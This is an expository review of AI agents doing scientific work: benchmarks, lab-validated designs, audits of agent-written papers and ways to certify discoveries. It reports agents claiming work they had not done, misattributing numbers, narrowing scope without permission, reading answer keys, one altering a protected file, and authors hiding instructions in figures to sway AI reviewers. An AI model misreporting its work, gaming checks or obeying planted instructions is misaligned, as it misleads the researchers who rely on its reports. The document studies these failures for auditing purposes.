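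Reilly and colleagues next took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence of advice to each. For the drug study, the advice was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a factor that was merely present. Astra then made the same decision as the laboratory in all five cases. The advice contained no new biology, but it indicated what to look for, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have found the answers alone. The result does suggest an easy way to improve agents' decisions, because a team can add general advice like this to an agent's instructions before an experiment starts.

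The 41% score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same tasks. A laboratory's actual decision isn't always the best one, and experts might disagree with many of the criteria. The makers also reworked any task that a test agent passed too easily, which lowers the scores. Each agent attempted each task once, and Astra's score has a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing a gap that its data could close.

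Unlike the previous two benchmarks, AISLE, from a group of universities and laboratories, makes agents deal with the results of their choices. DeepTech深科技 reports that the group connected seven models to robots in two laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments, mostly with coloured or acid-sensitive solutions. The models usually had 12 rounds to find a recipe with a given property. In Sydney, 3 of 54 runs met the strict target with four ingredients, and none of 54 did with eight. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 out of 100 when it optimised recipes in simulation and about 16 with the real equipment.

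The group also introduced hidden pipetting errors partway through some runs. The model got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. A Gemini model, which had been the best at finding recipes, recovered in none of its three runs. A Claude model retested an old recipe, got a different result and concluded that the system had changed, but it kept combining data from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to noise and never recovered.

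*GeneBench-Pro*, a benchmark for analysing genetic data, found that models as strong as Claude Opus 4.8 show the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. A written rule can help. For example, if a retested recipe gives a result outside the range of its earlier replicates, the software around the agent can set the old data aside until somebody finds the cause.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute about a robotic laboratory was over how to interpret measurements. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, bakes them and identifies the product by how it scatters X-rays. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, its team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

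Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They found that the automatic analysis had fitted many of the patterns poorly and had neglected disorder. The predicted crystals had a separate position for each element, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known disordered materials.

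Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later corrected the paper, as Sisson (2026) notes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*.

To settle the question, the team needed to compare each pattern with the patterns of known disordered materials as well as that of the predicted crystal. The critics mainly disputed the claim that the software could recognise a compound, which was separate from the claim that the robots could make it.

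### Discoveries that laboratories confirmed

Several agents' designs have since worked in laboratory tests. The table gives the number of candidates as well as the successes.

| Project | Candidates tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab, antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus (2025) | 92 | 2 had new or better binding to recent variants |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks, recipes for making a protein (February 2026) | Over 36,000 | The cost was about 40% below an earlier benchmark |
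| Claude, small proteins that bind to other proteins (August 2026) | 1,320 | 354 bound to their targets |
| Google, DNA that binds to myoglobin, third round (October 2026) | 549 | 184 bound |

The agents can't be ranked by the success rates in the table, because their tasks and standards for success differ. *With no need for sleep or food*, from CZ Biohub, describes James Zou and John Pak's collaboration on the Virtual Lab, in which a lead agent directs a team of specialist agents and a critic. *Virtual Lab of AI agents* reports two successes, but the goal was demanding because the fragments had to bind to new variants of the virus.

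Claude's protein designs were tested unusually well. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave the agent general instructions for a design campaign, but no starting sequence and no site on the target. Claude ran existing protein-design programs, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv wasn't told which version of Claude had produced the designs, so its staff couldn't favour one.

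*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets. A sixteenth target clumped and gave no usable measurements. The count of targets is less impressive than it sounds, because even if only 10% of designs worked and every target were equally easy, 30 designs per target would produce at least one binder for about 96% of the targets.

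The share of designs that worked is better evidence. It ranged from 22% to 35% depending on the setup, while Anthropic considers 10% to 15% typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That comparison would be more convincing if human experts had designed proteins for the same targets with the same tools and budget. The agent found no confirmed binders for maltose-binding protein, which has a notoriously smooth surface, and only weak ones for an artificial protein called BBF-14, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

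In the project with Ginkgo, GPT-5 searched for a cheaper mixture of cell extract and chemicals for making proteins without living cells. It proposed recipes, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the results went back to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% saving compared with a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

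A search like this suits an agent well because each test is cheap, harmless and directly related to the goal. In a search of more than 36,000 mixtures, though, the cost measured in fresh batches of the winning recipe is more reliable than the best reading from the search. The saving was shown only for the protein and conditions used in the project, so a laboratory making another protein would have to test the recipe again.

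## Checking the research papers that agents write

An agent that runs experiments can also write the paper about them, and a convincing paper may describe work that nobody did. But agents leave a fuller record than most human researchers do, because their code, logs and results are all on a computer. An auditor with access to these files can compare the paper with what the agent did.

### How to audit an agent's paper

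An audit has four steps:

1. Trace each number to the run that produced it. Finding the same number somewhere in the files isn't enough, because it may belong to a different experiment.
2. Compare the method in the paper with the code and the logs. A paper may report ten repetitions of an experiment when the log shows nine.
3. Rerun the code on a clean machine.
4. Ask whether the results answer the question, using the original instructions and not the agent's summary of them.

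For the third step, an auditor can recompute the paper's tables from the saved results. This takes little time but shows only that the paper matches its files. Running the experiments again also tests whether the files are genuine. Neither method will expose a fault in the code, since faulty code usually gives the same wrong answer every time. The auditor therefore also has to read the code.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

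Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested agents' papers for faults of this kind. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-up problems to 15 of their own papers. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. One scientist asked how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems were exploratory like this one, with no single score to improve.

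The scientists also listed the conditions that a successful paper must meet. Claude Opus 5 turned their notes into instructions and grading questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. Nine agents then attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the conditions in advance, along with the original paper and its code and data. It also had internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped before judging its work complete, the researchers' software restarted it, up to five times.

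The grading covered three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper's claims match the code and the logs.
- Completeness: the agent supplied everything required, such as a plan written before the evaluation and a log of each run.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's standard.

A paper met a condition only if it passed every question under that condition. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, answered each question four times. The paper passed a question if at least three answers were favourable.

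| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Papers that passed all integrity questions | Papers that passed at least 90% of them | Papers that met at least 90% of the scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
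| Five other agents | 54.4% to 65.3% | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 |

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only one paper, by Astra, was complete, and none fully met the scientist's standard. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that the agent hadn't done (68). For 128 papers, the agent didn't supply adequate files or records.

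Because a paper must pass every integrity question, the agents' scores for whole papers look worse than their results on individual questions. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the grades and counted 2,376 integrity questions, or about 18 per paper. An agent that passes each question 97.8% of the time would pass all 18 on about two-thirds of its papers, which is close to Astra's result. At 65% per question, it would pass all 18 on fewer than one in 2,000 papers. A score of 0 out of 15 therefore doesn't mean that everything in those papers was false, although the six weakest agents did fail at least a third of the questions about whether their papers were accurate.

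Many of the failures concern details. One paper listed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another described a model term that the final simulation never used. The failure rate was only about 1% on questions about obvious cheating, such as typing in a result instead of computing it.

To find out why agents fell short, Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was finished or correct. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four mathematical functions in two settings, but its program for launching the experiments left out one setting. It then wrote a second program to check for missing experiments, but based it on the same incomplete list, so the program reported that all 41 experiments were complete when four planned ones had never started. A check against the original plan would have found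 them.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote about the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21 runs, it reduced the scope of the work without permission. Extra time didn't seem to help. DeepSeek's agent took a median of 19.5 hours per paper and passed none of its integrity checks, while Astra took 1.3 hours. Lee and colleagues found no clear link between running time and quality when they compared papers by the same agent.

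### How reliable the grades are

Astra came first in a test that it also graded, so it may have favoured itself. Lee and colleagues checked its grading in two ways, but neither fully settles whether it did.

They first asked the original papers' authors to review follow-ups written by three of the other agents, without telling them which agent had written which. Astra's grades agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. On major weaknesses, the grading questions covered 94% of the scientists' criticisms, and Astra's grades agreed with 83% of those. On scientific quality and impact, the questions covered 75%, and the grades agreed with 64% of those. Astra's grading usually caught the problems that experts noticed, but these results don't measure how often it failed a paper over something an expert would have accepted.

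They then compared Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges by having each model grade the same 52 papers four times. Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 57.7% for Opus. This consistency was a good reason to prefer Astra, but it doesn't show that Astra's grades were correct.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide more direct evidence on favouritism. They had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity. It passed 12, whereas Astra had passed six of the same 30. The table shows the average share of integrity questions that each company's agents failed.

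| Agents from | Papers | Failed with Astra as judge | Failed with Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so bias by Astra probably doesn't explain their lead. Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the sample is too small to distinguish favouritism from chance. Nobody has asked experts to settle the cases where the judges disagreed. The ranking of the companies is therefore more reliable than the count of 114 failures, which might have been lower with a different judge.

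### Misattributed numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 211 reported results from the agents' papers by hand and found no proper source for 53 of them. Forty-seven of these were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, measure or experiment. The other six didn't appear in the files at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed.

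In one paper, the agent credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline it was trying to beat. Another gave a standard deviation where it should have given an average error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents more often attach real results to the wrong claims than invent numbers.

The four-in-five estimate is weaker evidence of misattribution than it seems, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted 1,351 reported numbers by seven in the last decimal place, about 88% of the shifted numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. The best evidence is therefore the individual cases where the reported number came from a closely related run.

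The same test shows why an auditor can't just search the files for a number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the number has the right label:

1. The program finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the entry's label. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(words in either place × words in the paper's passage). If the passage has ten words, the label has four and they share three, the score is 3/√(11 × 10), or 0.29.
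3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers.
4. It certifies the original number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered number.

For example, one paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program didn't certify the number. The human annotators agreed that the number had the wrong source.

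Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were properly supported. But it certified only about half of the supported numbers, and most of those it didn't certify were also supported, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number by hand, not evidence that it is wrong. A language model with the same evidence accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Of the 129 results that the researchers hadn't used to tune any method, 52 were accepted by both the program and the model, and 51 of those were right.

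An auditor should also check more than the headline results. Astra, as judge, rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the program certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The two measures may differ because the judge had only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, and Opus may have been more careful with its main results than with the rest. The papers averaged about 147 numbers each, too many to trace by hand, but an auditor can trace those that support the main conclusion and a random sample of the others. If 60 randomly chosen numbers are all correct, the share of wrong ones is probably below 5%.

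A team can prevent most misattribution by having software insert each number from a labelled result file, so that the agent never retypes it. Meta's agent for company experiments works similarly.

### Studies with more favourable results

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) found much less dishonesty. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

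Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on those ideas too soon. One agent was supposed to design a method for detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. After several attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no method based on the model's internal signals could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

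But when Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs, they found no significant reward hacking, and no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. The agents began with marketable claims, but reported negative results instead when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five errors before the final draft. In a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent also reported a negative finding.

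The other study, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), was much larger. Agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. People provided the equipment, budgets and topics, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

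The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before their studies came out. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

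Reading the code revealed serious faults. The agents had founded a journal, and its editor, also an agent, inspected the code of three submissions. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Recomputing the results from the papers' saved files would not have exposed any of these four faults.

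The agents also interpreted their results poorly. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is the same kind of mistake that Nguyen criticised, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents mistook errors from an overloaded server for a scientific finding.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) takes its headline from another of the study's comparisons, in which two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' papers against similar human preprints. The agents' papers scored about two points higher out of ten on rigour and 0.4 points lower on novelty. The rigour score deserves little weight because the models read only the text and couldn't tell whether it matched the code. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the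 first laboratory.

Another comparison, covering research on how models can keep learning new tasks, is clearer. About 90% of 166 conference papers by humans introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 20% of 125 studies by agents. However, the human papers had passed peer review, and the agent studies had not been selected in the same way.

### Why the findings differ

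The three studies gave agents different tasks and looked for different faults.

| Study | Papers | Task | Fault it looked for | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 135 | Pursue a scientist's idea under detailed conditions | Any mismatch between the paper and the record | A language model |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 3 | Answer an open question by any method | Hiding or misrepresenting work to make the results look better | The researchers |
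| The study of 936 agents | 936 | Work on topics chosen by each laboratory | Mainly numbers that don't match the saved results | Other agents |

The choice of model can't explain the whole difference. All 15 papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Lee and colleagues failed the integrity check, yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by the same model.

The studies' different definitions of failure probably explain much more. Kirgis and colleagues counted a paper as reward hacking only if it deceived its reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. An agent that wrote "ten repetitions" after running nine would fail the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, but wouldn't meet this definition. The two studies roughly agree on obvious cheating, which Lee and colleagues' judge also rarely found. Someone who plans to use the numbers in a paper needs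 the stricter standard, because a careless error can be as damaging as a deliberate one.

The tasks also differed in how much incentive and opportunity they gave agents to misreport their work. Lee and colleagues required particular experiments, records and results, which gave agents many chances to fall short and hide it. Kirgis and colleagues let agents choose their experiments and accepted negative findings. In the largest study, agents earned as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one. These conditions may have encouraged honesty, but neither study tested this. A team could test it by giving the same agent the same problem with and without a rule that negative results count equally.

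Three clean runs are also weak evidence. Even if agents misrepresented their work in 60% of such projects, three independent runs would all be clean about 6% of the time. The study of 936 agents doesn't have this problem, but its audits mostly tested whether numbers matched their files, which is only the first of the four steps.

### How many errors automated reviewers find

People can't check papers as fast as agents can write them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output. OpenAI released its 372 mathematical results in 722 manuscripts in October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day after finding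 serious errors.

An automated reviewer could do some of this checking, but judging it requires both recall, the share of real errors that it finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured recall for papers that estimate the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. They had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers and needed a way to check them. They drew up a classification of research errors called CRED and tested whether models could find a single known error planted in a paper. The best recall rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, reaching 99% in July 2026. In February, the best models had still missed one error in six. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

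The 99% recall is impressive, but it is for papers with one planted error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. The papers in *Into the Unknown* failed an average of 3.5 integrity questions each. The benchmark also covers only the types of error in its classification, so a reviewer could score 99% and still miss other kinds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

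Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a benchmark of 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all of which led to corrections or retractions. The best model at the time found about a fifth of them. Current models would probably do much better, but their score on planted errors doesn't show how much better.

### How many alleged errors are real

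High recall doesn't guarantee high precision. Suppose a reviewer with 99% recall checks 1,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong. It finds nearly all 20, but if it also objects to 5% of the 980 correct claims, it raises 49 false alarms. The author then has to investigate about 70 objections, only 29% of which are right.

In a November 2026 dispute, an audit that used Claude Opus 5.5, published on Casey Handmer's website, alleged 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) replied in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of the alleged errors were mistakes by the AI.

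A post announcing the audit said it covered 50,000 papers. Durrett points out that most received only a quick screening for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and chatbot-written text, and that this screening found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from just 659 papers, about 1.3 per paper.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the audit's findings. The first concerned a study of how the chemical composition of galaxies relates to their mass. According to the audit, the study's simulations matched the observations only because its authors had mixed different methods of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the original claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and didn't consider it an error. He also objected that the audit's corrected version relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally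 avoid using alone. Torrey had co-authored one of the papers that criticise the original claim, so he had little reason to defend it.

Durrett's reply shows that some of the allegations are wrong, but not how many. Torrey looked at papers he already knew, which may not be typical of the list. Experts could estimate the audit's precision by judging a random sample of its allegations. With a sample of 100, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

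Other projects have measured precision by checking what a reviewer reported. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that a GPT-5 system had reported in AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in a random sample of 2,500 papers. If its precision was the same there, about 3.9 mistakes per paper were real.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen papers in his field of mathematics. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. This is encouraging, but a reviewer whose flags are correct only 55% of the time would still be right five times in a row about one time in 20. Mathematics may also suit automated review unusually well, because a mathematician can often settle an objection by working through the disputed step.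 The first astrophysics allegation was harder to settle because it was partly about whether "match" was too strong a word.

The study of 936 agents tested both measures on reviewers that saw only the text. The reviewers found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts (69%) but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%), for a Youden's J of 0.06. The corrected papers mentioned the limitation, but the reviewers couldn't tell a disclosed problem from a hidden one. With only 16 pairs of papers, the exact value of J is uncertain.

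Running code was much more informative. An agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones, which a team that tested only the major criticisms would have missed. A team can use a language model to suggest possible errors, have an agent write a test for each, and ask experts to examine the tests that change the result.

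Even an accurate reviewer doesn't ensure a better paper. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer was right to reject the drafts, but because it rejected all of them, the study doesn't show whether it can tell good papers from bad ones.

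Authors can also adapt to automated review. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that an AI review of mathematics preprints found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers posted before August 2026, but in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may have made the newer papers more accurate. But if authors and reviewers use similar models, authors will remove the errors those models can find and leave the ones the models miss. The measured error rate would then fall by more than the true one.

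*No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes cases in which authors tried to manipulate reviewers by hiding instructions for AI systems in published figures. A reviewer that follows them may praise a bad paper, so a team should test its reviewer on papers with planted instructions as well as planted errors.

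## Confirming an agent's discovery

An agent's paper can match its code and logs exactly and still be wrong, because the agent may have found a pattern that exists only in its own data. To confirm a discovery, a team needs evidence the agent could not see or influence, and a test that a false discovery would probably fail.

### What makes a test hard to pass by luck

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, many researchers judge a test by its severity, meaning whether it was an honest and stringent attempt to prove the claim wrong. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) argues that specific, risky predictions make a test more informative.

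Suppose an agent claims that a compound kills a species of bacteria, and the claim has a 20% chance of being true. A weak test is to check whether treated wells look clearer than untreated ones. True claims pass 90% of the time, but false ones pass half the time because many compounds slow growth without killing the bacteria. A pass therefore raises the probability only from 20% to 31%.

A stricter test is whether a stated dose kills at least 99.9% of the bacteria in another laboratory, with a fresh batch of the compound. If true claims still pass 90% of the time but false ones only 2%, a pass raises the probability that the claim is true to 92%.

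### The order of work

Suppose an agent has written a program that picks compounds to test, and claims that it finds more active ones than the laboratory's current program. The team could confirm this in six steps:

1. State the claim and its smallest useful size. For example, changing programs might be worth the trouble only if the new one finds at least three more active compounds per 100 tested.
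2. Register the analysis. The team writes down the comparison, the sample size and the rules for discarding a failed plate. *Practical routes to preregistration* says the document needs a timestamp and must be impossible to alter without a record. An agent's analysis is itself a program, so the team can register the code.
3. Seal the test data. The team stores them where the agent's code can't reach them. Data that don't exist yet are safer still, because the agent can't have read them during training.
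4. Freeze the result. The team saves the final version of the agent's program and allows no more changes.
5. Run the test once. If the program fails and the agent improves it, the next version needs new test data.
6. Ask another group to replicate the result with its own compounds and instruments, so that it doesn't share the first group's faults.

The smallest useful size affects how the team reads the result. If the new program finds eight more active compounds per 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 14, the gain is statistically significant but may be too small to matter. An interval of 4 to 12 would confirm the claim, one of −3 to 2 would refute it, and one of −2 to 10 would leave the question open.

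A registered analysis can still be wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a study of 16 psychology papers that often departed from their registered plans, and warns that strictly following a faulty plan can also lead to invalid conclusions. A team can reduce this risk by running the registered code on invented data with a known answer before opening the real data.

Outside reviewers can also examine the plan, as in a registered report, where a journal reviews it and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* points out that supporters and opponents of a theory can use this process to agree on a fair test beforehand, which leaves both sides less room to explain away the result.

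### A registered test with an unclear result

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, followed much of this procedure. Their agent tried to improve a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. It could change the program and choose which mutations to measure next, in batches of 96. The measurements came from 36 existing datasets, and Zeng and Luo sealed a quarter of each.

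The researchers chose one main comparison in advance, between the agent's changes and random changes, and decided to count a difference below 0.02 in their measure of ranking accuracy as no difference. The agent's changes scored 0.008 lower than random changes, with a 95% interval from 0.034 lower to 0.018 higher. The test found no advantage for the agent, but it couldn't show that the two were equivalent, because the agent might be worse by more than 0.02.

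The agent did much better in other comparisons. When the researchers chose the mutations at random and let the agent change only the program, it gained 0.043 over leaving the program alone and improved the score in 31 of the 36 datasets. Zeng and Luo call this result exploratory because they hadn't named this comparison in advance, but it is a good candidate for a new registered test. They also disclose that they chose how to split the data after a small pilot, and that they discarded an earlier set of runs because of a programming error.

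### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Even a confirmed improvement may owe nothing to the agent's experiments. An agent might run 87 experiments and produce a design that the same model could have written on the first day from what it already knew. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a procedure for testing this, the Discovery Certification Protocol. It has three stages, which they call gates:

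- Gate 1 asks whether the result is a useful improvement. The team registers the model, budget and scoring rule, freezes the result and scores it on sealed data. The lower confidence limit of the gain must reach a registered minimum.
- Gate 2 asks whether fresh agents can reach the result without the experimental history. They use the same model and get the same starting information, tools and budget, along with every web page the first agent read. They can't see its experiments or make new measurements, but they may use any valid method. If even one comes within a small registered distance of the original score, the claim fails.
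- Gate 3, which is optional, asks whether truthful feedback helps. Pairs of agents start from the same saved point. One agent receives the real results of its experiments, and the other receives a neutral message, such as "no measurement". The gain from truthful feedback must exceed a registered minimum. Separate tasks with known answers check whether the wording of the neutral message affects performance.

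Ning and colleagues first tried the protocol on artificial problems. In one, an agent had to choose items to pack within several limits. A fresh agent found two solutions better than the original, so the claim failed. Results on two other problems, speeding up a database and optimising a simulated chemical reaction, passed all three gates, though the database result passed the third only after the team corrected its checking software. The two audits cost $61 and $54 in model use.

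They then audited two cases with real data. In one, programs predicted a yacht's water resistance from its hull and speed, and in the other, they classified radar signals from the ionosphere. Four on/off choices, such as whether to rescale the data, gave 16 versions of each program. The agent started with the performance of two versions, measured eight more and predicted the other six. Its score depended on how accurately the completed table of results showed the effect of each choice.

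| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0 | 0.10 |
| Agent's score | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Score that counted as reaching the result | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Best score among 96 fresh agents | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Reached the result with truthful feedback | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Reached the result with neutral feedback | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gain from truthful feedback (99% interval) | −8 to 57 points | 9 to 78 points |

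Both results passed the first two gates. None of the 96 fresh agents reached either result, so with 99% confidence, a fresh agent would succeed less than 4.7% of the time.

The fresh agents had a much harder task, though. They had to guess 14 of the 16 entries in the table, while the original agent had to guess six, because the scoring program inserted that agent's eight measurements. In the ionosphere case, inserting those measurements and filling the six gaps with an average would have scored 0.43, more than any fresh agent did. The audit shows that the measurements were necessary, which is unsurprising because they make up half of the answer. The original agent's predictions also added 0.23 to the score in the ionosphere case and 0.47 in the yacht case.

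The third gate was inconclusive in both cases. It required the lower limit of the gain to be at least 30 points, and neither case came close. The checks on the neutral message also fell short, because one yacht agent altered a protected file and the ionosphere results were too uncertain. But feedback probably helped. In nine of the yacht pairs, exactly one agent won, and it was always the one with truthful feedback. If feedback made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 512.

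Ning and colleagues ran all the audits themselves. They have issued no formal certificates, which under their rules require an independent authority to approve the plan, hold the sealed data and sign the result. The 4.7% limit applies only to the DeepSeek model and budget they used, and a stronger model might reach the same results without any measurements.

### What zero failures prove

The 4.7% limit comes from a formula that works for any event that never occurred in a series of trials, such as a fresh agent reaching the result or a robot spilling a sample. If the event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to α, the accepted risk of setting the limit too low:

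(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 96 trials and α = 0.01, the limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or 4.7%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for side effects in small groups of patients.

When p is small, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation becomes −np = −3. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

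| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

A hundred clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no other failures.

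Drug-safety specialists call this shortcut the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make some side effects look more common than they are, because it gives the highest rate the data allow, not an estimate of the true rate. After a small trial, that limit is high even for a side effect that never happens.

The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no reported harm to ask how carefully the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. If a check catches only half of all failures, 100 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The trials must also resemble later use, so 100 clean runs with one batch of reagents are weak evidence about the next batch.

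The limit in Gate 2 applies to a single attempt. If a fresh agent succeeds 4.7% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 38%. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If the true rate is 1%, an audit of 96 attempts has only a 62% chance of including at least one success.

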